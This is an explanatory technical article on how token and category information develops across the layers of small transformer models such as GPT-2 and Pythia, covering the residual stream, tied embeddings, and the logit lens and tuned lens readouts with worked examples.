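# How token and meaning information develops across the layers of small transformer language models

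## How a small transformer turns tokens into predictions

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers that share the same design, and each layer revises the numbers it receives from the layer below. A researcher can stop the computation after any layer and convert the numbers into words to see what the model would predict if the stack ended there. Any method of doing this conversion is called a readout. Researchers use readouts to follow how information builds up across the layers. For example, they can find the layer at which foods separate from animals, or the layer at which many likely words narrow to one.

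Much of this research uses small models, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The *Model Selection Guide*, an online handbook chapter for researchers who study model internals, describes the GPT-2 family as the most studied and as fast to run even without a graphics card. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained the four GPT-2 models on WebText, a collection of millions of webpages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and 124 million parameters.

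### One position through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 splits the text "The cat ate the" into four tokens, one per word, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. At each of the four positions, it predicts the next token. According to the Hugging Face model card for GPT-2, the training targets are the input sequence shifted one token to the right, and a mask keeps the prediction at any position from using later tokens. At the fourth position, the model therefore starts with the token "the" and has to end with a prediction of the fifth token.

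The model first looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers (the model's width) for each vocabulary token. Adding the row for "the" to a second learned vector for position four gives the layer 0 vector. This vector contains nothing yet about a cat or eating, so it would be the same at the fourth position of "The pilot landed the".

Twelve blocks follow, each with an attention module and a feed-forward module. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, set out the arithmetic. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each block. Every head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are 64 numbers long in this model. For the fourth position, the head takes the dot product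 of that position's query with the key of each position from one to four and divides by 8, the square root of 64. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns the four results into weights. The head then outputs the weighted average of the four values:

head_i = Σ_{j≤i} A_ij v_j, where A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / 8)

The model joins the twelve heads' outputs end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and mixes them using another learned matrix. This is how information about "ate" can reach the position of "the".

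The feed-forward module works on each position separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 768. Dar and colleagues point out that this module, like attention, has the form of keys and values. Each of the 3,072 hidden units compares the incoming vector with a stored key, and the strength of the match determines how much of a stored value vector goes into the output. These keys and values are fixed parameters, whereas attention computes its own from the text. Feed-forward modules hold the largest share of the model's parameters. The *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, counts 56.7 million of the 124.4 million parameters in these modules, 38.6 million in the token embedding matrix and 28.3 million in attention.

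Each module works on a normalized copy of the vector. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. The division changes only the vector's length, but subtracting the mean and scaling each coordinate separately can also change its direction. A readout that skips normalization may therefore rank tokens differently from one that keeps it. Dar and colleagues leave this step out of their analysis on the ground that it changes a vector's length and not its direction.

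After block 12 comes a final normalization, LN, and then the unembedding matrix, which holds a vector u_v for every token v in the vocabulary. The score of a token, its logit, is a dot product, and a softmax over all 50,257 logits gives the probabilities:

z_v = u_v · LN(h_12)

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

The relative probabilities of tokens depend only on the differences between their logits. If the logit for "food" is one unit higher than the logit for "mouse", "food" is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the two values are.

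### The residual stream

Both modules add their output to the vector they started from. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, write the whole block as one update:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, and F_ℓ stands for everything the next block computes. This notation omits that attention also uses the vectors at earlier positions, and that in GPT-2 the feed-forward module receives the sum of h_ℓ and attention's output. In full, the block computes a = h_ℓ + Attn(LN(h_ℓ)) and then h_{ℓ+1} = a + FF(LN(a)), where each LN has its own learned scale and shift.

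The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Applying the update twelve times shows what the last layer consists of:

h_12 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_11(h_11)

The final vector is the embedding plus twelve updates, so there are thirteen states to decode, from layer 0 (the embedding) to layer 12 (the stream after block 12). Layer numbering varies between papers. For example, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) numbers the 48 blocks of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) from 0 to 47, so "layer 0" in its plots is the output of the first block.

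Two vectors can only be added if they have the same length, so every block must return 768 numbers. The unembedding matrix can therefore multiply the stream at any layer, which is the basis of the readout known as the logit lens. However, the same direction can have different meanings at different layers. In a model of width 2, for example, the first coordinate at layer 3 might signal that a food word is coming. If the stream there is (1, 0) and block 4 adds (−1, 1), the stream at layer 4 is (0, 1). All of the information is now in the second coordinate, where later blocks can use it, but a readout that checks only the first coordinate will miss it.

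The same thing can happen in 768 dimensions. For any rotation R, adding (R − I)h to h, where I is the identity matrix, gives Rh, so a block that only adds to the stream can in principle rotate all of it. *interpreting GPT* uses rotation to argue that a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 and yet have intermediate vectors that decode to nonsense.

The post also gives two reasons to expect less drift than this allows. A block with nothing to contribute can add something close to zero, which leaves every direction where it was. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. These tendencies don't hold everywhere, so the drift in a given model has to be measured. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) notes that intermediate layers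 often do not share the final layer's basis.

### Tied and untied embedding matrices

The model uses token vectors twice, first to turn the input token into a vector and then to turn the last vector into scores. A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix for both steps, while an untied model learns a separate matrix for each.

Because of tying, decoding layer 0 mostly returns the input token. Let e_v be the shared vector of token v, ignoring normalization and position. Decoding the raw embedding of "the" gives token v the score e_v · e_the. The score of "the" itself is the squared length of its vector, and another token can score higher only if its vector is longer. *interpreting GPT* describes the result as close to a distribution that puts all its probability on the input. The match is not exact because 50,257 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in a space of at most 1,600 dimensions,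 the width of GPT-2 XL, and related tokens receive some of the score.

Predicting the current token again is almost always wrong, since "the" rarely follows "the". The twelve blocks of GPT-2 small have to add enough to cancel or outweigh the starting vector. The raw scores are also symmetric, unlike any language. Because e_cat · e_the equals e_the · e_cat, "cat" after "the" scores the same as "the" after "cat", so word order has to come from the blocks and the normalization. As *interpreting GPT* observes, the longer the stream resembles the current token, the fewer blocks remain to build the next one.

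In an untied model, the readout of layer 0 need not return the input token. The input and output matrices can instead map "the" straight to its most common followers. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its output vector in two untied models and found average cosine similarities of 0.012 in OLMo-1B-0724, a model of about a billion parameters, and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, so before any transformation a token's two vectors show almost no alignment on average. Even with the best-fitting linear map from one matrix to the other, the average for OLMo reached only 0.574. The smaller Pythia models are also untied, so their two matrices probably don't line up either, but these measurements do not cover them.

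Designers of small models often tie the embedding and unembedding matrices because these make up such a large share of the parameters. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that the two matrices hold about 73% of the parameters in Pythia-70M, against 25% in Pythia-410M. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among current models that tie them, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that don't. Tying also affects how well early layers can be decoded, more through training than through arithmetic.

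### The models

Most of the evidence on small models comes from four families.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 124M | tied |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355M | tied |
| OPT-125M | 12 | 768 | 125M | tied |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 70M | untied |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 162M | untied |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 405M | untied |
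| TinyStories models | 1 to 8 | 64 to 1,024 | 1M to 33M | tied |

Older papers label the two GPT-2 models 117M and 345M, parameter counts that OpenAI later corrected. OPT is Meta's family of open models, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists both OPT and GPT-2 as families in which tying is standard. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia suite for studying how knowledge develops during training, and the suite includes model copies saved at many points in that process.

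Two pairs of models in the table are closely matched. Pythia-160M has the same depth and width as GPT-2 small, and Lopardo and colleagues calculate that it would have 123.7 million parameters if its matrices were tied, almost exactly as many as GPT-2 small. Pythia-410M matches GPT-2 medium in the same way. Much of the difference in parameter count within each pair comes from Pythia's second matrix. Tying may not explain every difference in their readouts, however, because the families also differ in training data and architectural details.

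The TinyStories models are much smaller. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, trained them on synthetic stories that use only words a typical three- or four-year-old would understand, and limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most common tokens. The models with 1, 2.5, 8.3 and 28 million parameters have eight layers. Two models with 33 million parameters have four and two layers, and one with 21 million has a single layer. They all follow the architecture of GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3 whose smaller versions tie their embeddings. The single-layer model goes from token to prediction in one step, from layer 0 to layer 1, yet it writes passable English. When a prompt stopped after saying that Alice was so tired when she got home that she "went", the model continued "to bed with a big smile on her face".

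### Two kinds of category, and what "emerges" can mean

A semantic category is a set of words related in meaning, such as animals or foods. In "The cat ate the ...", the current-word category at "cat" is animals, and the next-word category at the final "the" is probably foods. A claim that a category becomes readable at some layer means little unless it specifies whether the category is that of the current word or the next word.

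The current-word category can come straight from the embedding lookup table, before any block has run. Lee and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen token embeddings in GPT-2 medium and found Mazda, Hyundai and Toyota near "Nissan", and "cops", RCMP and NYPD near "police". Not every token has neighbours with related meanings. The fragment "acial" has neighbours such as "racial" and "acebook", which have little in common with it except spelling. When a word spans several tokens or has several meanings, the model needs context even for the current-word category.

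The next-word category at the final "the" cannot come from the lookup table, because "the" has the same embedding regardless of what the cat did. A readout at layer 0 can at best return what tends to follow "the" in general. Any information specific to eating has to come from earlier tokens through attention.

The claim that a category "emerges" at a certain layer can mean any of three things. One is that the category becomes decodable there. For example, some readout recovers "food" better than chance at layer 5, but no readout does so at layer 4. This is seldom the interesting question for the current word, because the token's identity enters at layer 0 and its usual category comes with it.

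Another meaning is that the category becomes easier to decode. At first only a complicated classifier can extract the information, but later a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the stream) or the model's own unembedding matrix is enough. Ease of decoding depends on the readout. In the two-coordinate example above, one fixed readout lost the content even though the content stayed constant. It also depends on the position being decoded. *interpreting GPT* describes a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 XL correctly predicts the second "plasma", but at the position where it makes that prediction, the word ranks poorly in the readout until the last few layers. The post infers that the model kept a representation of the token all along and retrieved it late. That may well be right, but the representation could also have stayed at the position of the first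 "plasma" until attention copied it to the later position, which would have held nothing to decode before then.

The third meaning is that the model begins to use the category, in the sense that its predictions depend on it. Decoding cannot establish this. A probe may find "animal" in a vector that no later block responds to. The test is to change the stream and see whether the output changes too. Lee and colleagues do this with steering vectors, directions associated with a concept or behaviour, which they add to the update:

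h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + αv

The vector v is the direction and α sets its strength. In their GPT-2 experiment, they subtracted a direction for toxicity while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text. If the output changes after such an edit, later computation responds to the direction. Showing that the model relies on the direction for ordinary text also requires removing only what the model itself put there and checking that the prediction gets worse. The model can also use a direction before it is easy to decode, because the next block has its own learned matrices, which can pick out a direction that the unembedding matrix still turns into nonsense.

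## Decoding intermediate layers with the model's own output matrix

The simplest readout uses only parts that the model already has. It takes the residual stream at layer ℓ, applies the model's final normalization LN, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, as the model itself does after its last block:

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U · LN(h_ℓ))

The result, q_ℓ, gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The blogger nostalgebraist named this readout the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*. A commenter later pointed out that essentially the same technique had appeared a few months earlier in a paper on BERT, a model that fills in masked words.

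The lens needs no training. In GPT-2 small, it gives thirteen distributions at each position, one for each layer from 0 to 12. This sequence is the position's prediction trajectory. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual display as a grid of layers and positions in which each cell shows the top token and one number, such as its probability.

### Leaving out the later blocks

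Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the residual sum. In GPT-2 small, the final vector is the stream at layer ℓ plus everything that the remaining blocks add:

h_12 = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + … + F_11(h_11)

Setting every F in this sum to zero leaves h_12 = h_ℓ. The model's output step then computes softmax(W_U · LN(h_ℓ)), which is the logit lens. The readout at layer 6 is therefore exactly what GPT-2 small would output if its last six blocks added nothing.

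No updates follow layer 12, so the lens must reproduce the model's real output there. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, checks this on every prompt. The check would catch, for example, a program that normalizes the last state twice, because the second pass would apply the learned scale and shift again.

The lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, but the model was never trained to stop there. GPT-2 small's first six blocks were always trained with the other six in place, and training never directly optimized layer 6 to be readable through W_U. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how language models choose between writing systems, warns that early readouts can be poorly calibrated for this reason, and it restricts its analysis to the last ten layers.

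### A five-token example

Suppose a model with a five-token vocabulary has read "The vet fed the" and must predict the next token. The following logits are invented.

| | the | cat | dog | bread | soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, logit | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2, probability | 0.649 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Layer 6, logit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 6, probability | 0.139 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
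| Layer 12, logit | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 12, probability | 0.006 | 0.935 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

At layer 2, the exponentials are e³ = 20.1 for "the" and e¹ = 2.7 for each other token. They sum to 31.0, so the probability of "the" is 20.1/31.0 = 0.649. The same calculation gives the other rows.

Several measures can summarize such a trajectory, and they don't always lead to the same conclusion. Here, entropy and KL divergence are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

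| Layer | Top token | Rank of "cat" | Entropy | KL(final‖layer) | KL(layer‖final) | Mass on animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the | tied for 2nd | 1.14 | 2.12 | 3.32 | 0.18 |
| 6 | cat and dog tie | tied for 1st | 1.31 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| 12 | cat | 1st | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The top token is the easiest measure to read, but it discards the most information. At layer 6, adding 0.01 to the logit of either "cat" or "dog" would make that token the sole winner, although the distribution would hardly change. The prediction depth is the layer after which the top token no longer changes. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses the term "settling layer" for the same thing. In the example, "cat" leads alone only at layer 12, so the prediction depth is somewhere above layer 6.

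Rank is more lenient because it shows whether a token was already near the top of a layer's predictions. Studies normally report it for the model's final top prediction, which may differ from the actual next token in the text. To assess whether a layer's prediction is correct, studies measure its accuracy on the actual next token or its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average of −ln q_ℓ for that token.

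Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(q) = −Σ_v q(v) ln q(v)

For five tokens, entropy ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to ln 5 = 1.61, when all are equally likely. In the example, it rises between layers 2 and 6 before falling. Layer 2 has lower entropy than layer 6 because its readout concentrates on "the", which is a bad guess. Low entropy therefore shows that a readout is concentrated, but not whether it is concentrated on anything useful.

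KL divergence compares the whole distribution with the final one, p:

KL(final‖layer) = Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v) / q_ℓ(v))

At layer 2, "cat" adds 0.935 × ln(0.935/0.088) = 2.21 to the divergence, and the other four tokens together subtract 0.09, for a total of 2.12 nats. At layer 6, "cat" adds 0.84 and the others subtract 0.14, for a total of 0.70 nats. At layer 12, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is 0. Some papers report bits instead. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, so 2.12 nats is about 3.06 bits.

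KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(final‖layer) weights each token by its final probability, so it is large when a layer gives little probability to the eventual answer. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* uses KL(layer‖final), which is large when a layer gives high probability to tokens that have almost no probability in the final output. Most of the 3.32 at layer 2 comes from the probability on "the". The study also keeps only the 256 most probable tokens of each distribution, sets missing entries to 10⁻⁹ and rescales, so its values are not comparable with divergences over a full vocabulary.

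The last column is category mass, the total probability on all tokens of one semantic category. Animals and foods each have a mass of 0.18 at layer 2. By layer 6, animals have 0.76 and foods 0.10, while the choice between "cat" and "dog" is still completely undecided. If real models determine the category before the word, their readouts should show this pattern. Category mass is harder to measure with a real vocabulary because many words take several tokens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracks only the first token of such words, which other words may share. Lincroft and colleagues found in a workshop with philosophy students that the lens works best when the continuation is a single predictable token.

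All of these measures apply at a single position, and averaging them over a corpus can hide a consistent preference for certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore average the probability that the lens gives each token across a dataset, do the same for the final layer, and call the KL divergence between the two average distributions the bias of the lens. A biased lens favours the same tokens whatever the text contains, but a lens can also be wrong at every position without being biased if its errors cancel out.

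### Normalization and other variants

Published versions of the lens differ most in how they treat the final normalization. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, write the operation in GPT-2 as

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m)/s + b

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, γ is the learned scale, b is the learned shift, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The decoder in *interpreting GPT* left out γ and b.

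Later versions usually include both. For example, *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) applies the full normalization to GPT-2 small. The paper calls its readout a "tuned logit lens", but the formula contains no trained map, so it is the plain logit lens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the lens as W_U h_ℓ, with no normalization.

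The shift has an effect that is easy to overlook. Multiplying LN(x) by the unembedding vector u_v splits the logit of token v into two terms:

z_v = u_v · (γ ⊙ (x − m)/s) + u_v · b

The term u_v · b is the same for every text, position and layer. Kobayashi and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.78 between this term and word frequency in GPT-2 small. They also removed b from the final layer of all four GPT-2 models and compared each model's average prediction with the word frequencies in its training corpus. They also measured perplexity (lower is better) on human-written text.

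| GPT-2 model | KL to word frequencies, with b | Without b | Perplexity, with b | Without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

nostalgebraist worked with GPT-2 XL, where leaving out the shift probably made little difference, at least near the end of the stack. The same omission in GPT-2 small would distort even the final layer.

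Including b can also make a layer appear to favor common words when its own state does not. In the five-token example, if b adds 2 to the logit of "the" and nothing to the others, subtracting it at layer 2 leaves the logits (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so "the" ranked first there only because of b. At layer 12, the same subtraction only raises the probability of "cat" from 0.935 to 0.940. Common words at the top of an early readout are therefore weak evidence about what the stream contains.

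Other variants change which parts of the model run. The version that Belrose and colleagues attribute to a later notebook by nostalgebraist drops the middle blocks but keeps the last one. For GPT-2 small this would be

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U · LN(h_ℓ + F_11(h_ℓ)))

Passing an intermediate layer's vector through the last block before applying the output matrix W_U can help when that block does much to convert the residual stream into a form that W_U can decode. But the block then receives its input from an earlier layer than it normally does.

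*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, decodes the stream before each attention module and again before each feed-forward module, using the normalization layer that belongs to each point. In GPT-2 small, this would give 25 readings per position rather than 13, enough to separate the effects of attention from those of the feed-forward module.

### What the 2020 post found

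*interpreting GPT* applied the lens to the 48-block GPT-2 XL, using a passage from the GPT-3 paper's abstract as its main example. Many early guesses were wrong but plausible. After "GPT-3, an", the guesses included "enormous" and "massive", where the abstract has "autoregressive". After "an aut", an early layer gave "oreceptor" and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess was first "million" and finally a comma, but the correct word was "billion".

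Nostalgebraist described a typical sequence based on such cases. The earliest layers sometimes decoded to nonsense, such as "Garland". The next layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and later layers gave better ones. Some positions skipped some of these stages. By the middle layers, the model's final top guess was usually already among the leading candidates, even where their order was still wrong. When a text repeated itself exactly, however, the repetition showed up only in the upper half of the network, even after several rounds.

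KL(final‖layer) dropped sharply after the first block and then declined smoothly. nostalgebraist concluded that the model discards its input, the current token, almost at once and works on predictions from then on. This was the observation that surprised nostalgebraist most, since one might expect the stream to change gradually from resembling the input in the lower layers to resembling the output in the upper layers.

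Much of this drop comes from the measure. At layer 0, GPT-2's readout puts nearly all its probability on the current token. If it gives "cat" a probability of 10⁻¹³ and the final layer gives "cat" 0.935, that one token adds about 28 nats. A uniform distribution over all 50,257 tokens, which contains no information, is at most ln 50,257 = 10.8 nats from the final output. The first block could therefore cause a large drop just by spreading the probability out, without finding any good candidates.

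Commenters raised a related objection, and nostalgebraist added a section that softened the claim. KL divergence isn't a distance, so a falling KL(final‖layer) does not show a path from the input to the output. In the new section, nostalgebraist measured KL(input‖layer) instead. Because the input distribution puts almost all of its probability on the current token, this is close to −ln q_ℓ(current token). In the five-token example, where the current token is "the", this value would be 0.43 at layer 2, 1.97 at layer 6 and 5.07 at layer 12.

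In GPT-2 XL, this measure still jumped after the first block, but far less. The current token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257 tokens. Its rank depended on context, and the ranks of the first, second and third commas in the same passage changed very differently across layers. So the resemblance to the input fades quickly, but often not completely. The lens alone can't show why it fades so early.

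nostalgebraist also returned to the "plasma" text, where the lens had recovered the repeated word only in the last few layers. But at the position of the first "plasma", the word kept a very high rank through the layers. This fits the explanation that the information stayed at the earlier position until attention copied it across, though a plot of ranks cannot show the copying. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers especially preserve rare tokens, but noted that "G" and "PT", from the first mention of GPT in the other passage, survived much less well.

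This evidence comes from a few passages and one model, with no averages over a corpus. It shows that the lens can give readable results, but not how often it does. Barez and colleagues still describe the same general pattern, in which early predictions are diffuse and later layers narrow them towards the output, though they note exceptions.

### Why intermediate layers are readable at all

The architecture doesn't guarantee readable layers, since blocks could rotate the stream. *interpreting GPT* attributes GPT-2's readable layers to residual connections and weight decay. Weight decay favours small changes because it penalizes the squares of the weights. If a change of size 12 in a single block incurs a penalty of 12² = 144, splitting it into twelve changes of size 1, one per block, incurs a total penalty of only 12. Residual connections and weight decay both favour a stream that moves gradually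 towards its final form, and W_U can decode a vector that is already close to that form.

This account is plausible, but the post did not test it, for instance by training models without weight decay. It also predicts gradual change everywhere, including at the first block, where nostalgebraist saw a jump. Almost every transformer has residual connections, so they can't explain why some models are much easier to read than others.

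### Evidence from smaller models

In May 2021, nostalgebraist announced a second notebook that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including the GPT-Neo family. Belrose and colleagues report that the lens failed to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo models in that work, and that keeping the last block helped only partly. They say the simple lens "works reasonably well for GPT-2". The very small TinyStories models also use the GPT-Neo architecture, but they may not share the problem because they were trained on different data.

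*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner who had AI help with the code, provides a more precise test on GPT-2 small. It tests a newer readout, the Jacobian lens, against the logit lens as a baseline. On 60 prompts, it records the rank of the model's final top token in each layer's readout. With the logit lens, the median rank was between 1 and 43 at all eleven layers tested in GPT-2 small, and 220 at the lowest layer in GPT-2 medium.

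Most of GPT-2 small's early success comes from the shift b, which adds a fixed preference for common tokens, and these are often the right answer. Subtracting its contribution worsens the median rank at the lowest layer from 43 to 910, so the original ranks don't show that the model has nearly found its answer after very little computation. A rank of 910 is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the stream does seem to contain some information about the final token, unless the remaining parts of the readout also favour common words.

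The early layers look weaker when measured by accuracy. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran the lens on 1,000 TinyStories texts with GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. They report the difference and ratio between the two models' accuracies at matched layers, and the accuracies given here are calculated from those figures. For GPT-2 small, the top token is the correct next token about 4% of the time at the lowest layer, 11% around the middle and 19% about two-thirds of the way up. Because the reported figures are rounded, the last layer's accuracy can only be placed between 16% and 26%.

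These figures are compatible with the ranks. A layer can place the model's final choice among its top 43 candidates in most positions and still seldom rank the correct word first. The two tests also used different texts and different targets, with the model's own final choice as the target in one and the word in the story in the other.

Layer number alone is a poor basis for comparing DistilGPT-2 with GPT-2 small. The ratio at the fifth of DistilGPT-2's six layers is 3.95, meaning its readout there is almost four times as accurate as GPT-2 small's at the same layer number. (The paper's text says DistilGPT-2 underperforms here, which contradicts the paper's definition of the ratio.) At that point, DistilGPT-2 has one block left and GPT-2 small has seven. The ratio falls to 1.35 when layers are matched by relative depth.

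The logit lens may also work unusually well on GPT-2. OPT-125M has the same depth and width as GPT-2 small and also ties its embeddings, but Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token for this model is often the current input token in more than half of the layers.

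## Why direct decoding fails in early layers, and the corrections

In BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models, the logit lens often returns the input token in more than half of the layers, the same problem Belrose and colleagues found in OPT-125M. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model, the lens also gives that token a very high probability at many layers and positions. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model predicts a repeat of nearly every word until the upper layers change the prediction.

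Tied embeddings explain why the input token appears at layer 0, but not why it still appears in later layers. GPT-2 also ties its embeddings, and its readouts move away from the input after the first block. The difference more likely comes from how the later blocks change the residual stream, which the logit lens leaves out.

### Updates that do not average to zero

Leaving out the later updates can bias the decoding unless they average zero over many texts, and training doesn't require them to. Later blocks can add roughly the same vector at every position, and earlier blocks can come to depend on that addition.

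Suppose a model has width 2 and no normalization. The unembedding vector of "the" is (−1, 0) and that of "cat" is (0, 1). The stream at layer 6 is (−3, 1), and the later blocks add (3, 0) in every text. The final vector is then (0, 1), which scores "cat" at 1 and "the" at 0. The logit lens at layer 6 leaves out the (3, 0), so it scores "the" at 3 and "cat" at 1. Its score for "the" is 3 too high in every text.

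One constant vector per layer repairs this. Belrose and colleagues make it their first correction, adding a learned b_ℓ to the stream before decoding:

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U · LN(h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

### Drift of the coordinates

Adding a constant vector can't correct a readout when a signal moves from one coordinate to another. In the earlier two-coordinate example, block 4 turned (1, 0) into (0, 1) when a food word was coming. Correcting layer 3 requires adding (−1, 1) in those texts and (0, 0) in texts with no food signal, so no single vector works for both. A matrix that copies the first coordinate into the second and then sets the first to zero works for both.

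Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in Pythia-12B. At each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the stream, which records how much each coordinate varies across texts and which coordinates vary together. They compared layers using a cosine similarity for matrices:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and B. The similarity fell as the distance between layers grew. The covariance also often changed sharply at the last layer. The logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the last layer's coordinates.

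Pythia-12B is more than 70 times the size of Pythia-160M, so small models may drift more or less than this. Covariance is also an incomplete measure of drift. If the directions for "food" and "animal" swap between two layers and activations vary equally along both, the covariance matrix stays the same, but direct decoding confuses the two meanings.

### A few very large dimensions

Some coordinates of the stream vary far more than the others. Belrose and colleagues call these rogue dimensions and note that they are spread unevenly across layers. In Pythia-12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. The smooth drift described above became visible only after the researchers removed them, because two layers that share one very large coordinate look almost identical even if all their other coordinates differ.

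Layer normalization spreads the effect of such a coordinate to all the others. Suppose that 767 of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and the last one is 300. The standard deviation of the vector is then about 10.9 instead of 1. Dividing by it shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.09 and the large one to about 28. The logits then depend mostly on the value of each token's vector at that one coordinate. They also depend more on the learned shift b of the final normalization, which is added after the division and so doesn't shrink.

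If a later block cancels the large value, the ordinary coordinates count about eleven times as much in the final readout as in the early one. An early state can therefore contain a good prediction that the logit lens does not show. Belrose and colleagues warn that this can make the lens's perplexity spuriously high.

### Bias towards certain tokens

A missing constant or a large coordinate can make the lens favour the same tokens in every text, which raises its bias. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens is around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, even though this version of the lens keeps the model's last block. At that level of bias, the lens gives tokens, on a weighted geometric average, between one sixteenth and one thirty-second of the probability they get at the final layer.

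For comparison, Belrose and colleagues computed the same divergence between the average final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B and got 0.0068 bits. The average token frequencies predicted by these two models, despite their very different sizes, are far closer to each other than those decoded from most of GPT-Neo's layers are to its final output. But 4 to 5 bits is not a good guess for GPT-2 small, because the logit lens is known to do badly on the GPT-Neo family, and a model with 2.7 billion parameters is above the range of small models.

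Bias affects how a prediction trajectory can be interpreted. Suppose the lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.30 at layer 4 and the final layer gives it 0.05. Anyone who knows these averages can predict that the probability of "the" will fall in the next text before reading it. Belrose and colleagues point out that rational beliefs can't move in a predictable direction, because a rational agent would already have made the adjustment. Part of the fall between layer 4 and the output therefore comes from the readout rather than from the model's use of context.

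### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned matrix to the learned constant:

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U · LN(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Every layer has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ. Training changes only these maps, to minimize the average of KL(final‖layer) over a large sample of text. Each map starts as the identity with b_ℓ = 0, which is equivalent to the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, about 66 million in all.

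In GPT-2 small, one such map has 768² + 768 = 590,592 parameters. Training a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would take 38.6 million parameters per layer. Belrose and colleagues also tried this and found that it needed more training and often ended with worse perplexity.

The loss also works against bias. Suppose the lens could add a separate constant c_v to the logit of each token. The derivative of the average loss with respect to c_v is

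E[q_ℓ(v)] − E[p(v)]

where p is the final distribution. At the minimum this is zero for every token, so the lens's average prediction equals the model's and the bias disappears. The real lens has 768 adjustable constants for 50,257 tokens and applies them before normalization, so it can only approximate this. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the measured bias of the tuned lens was much lower than that of the logit lens.

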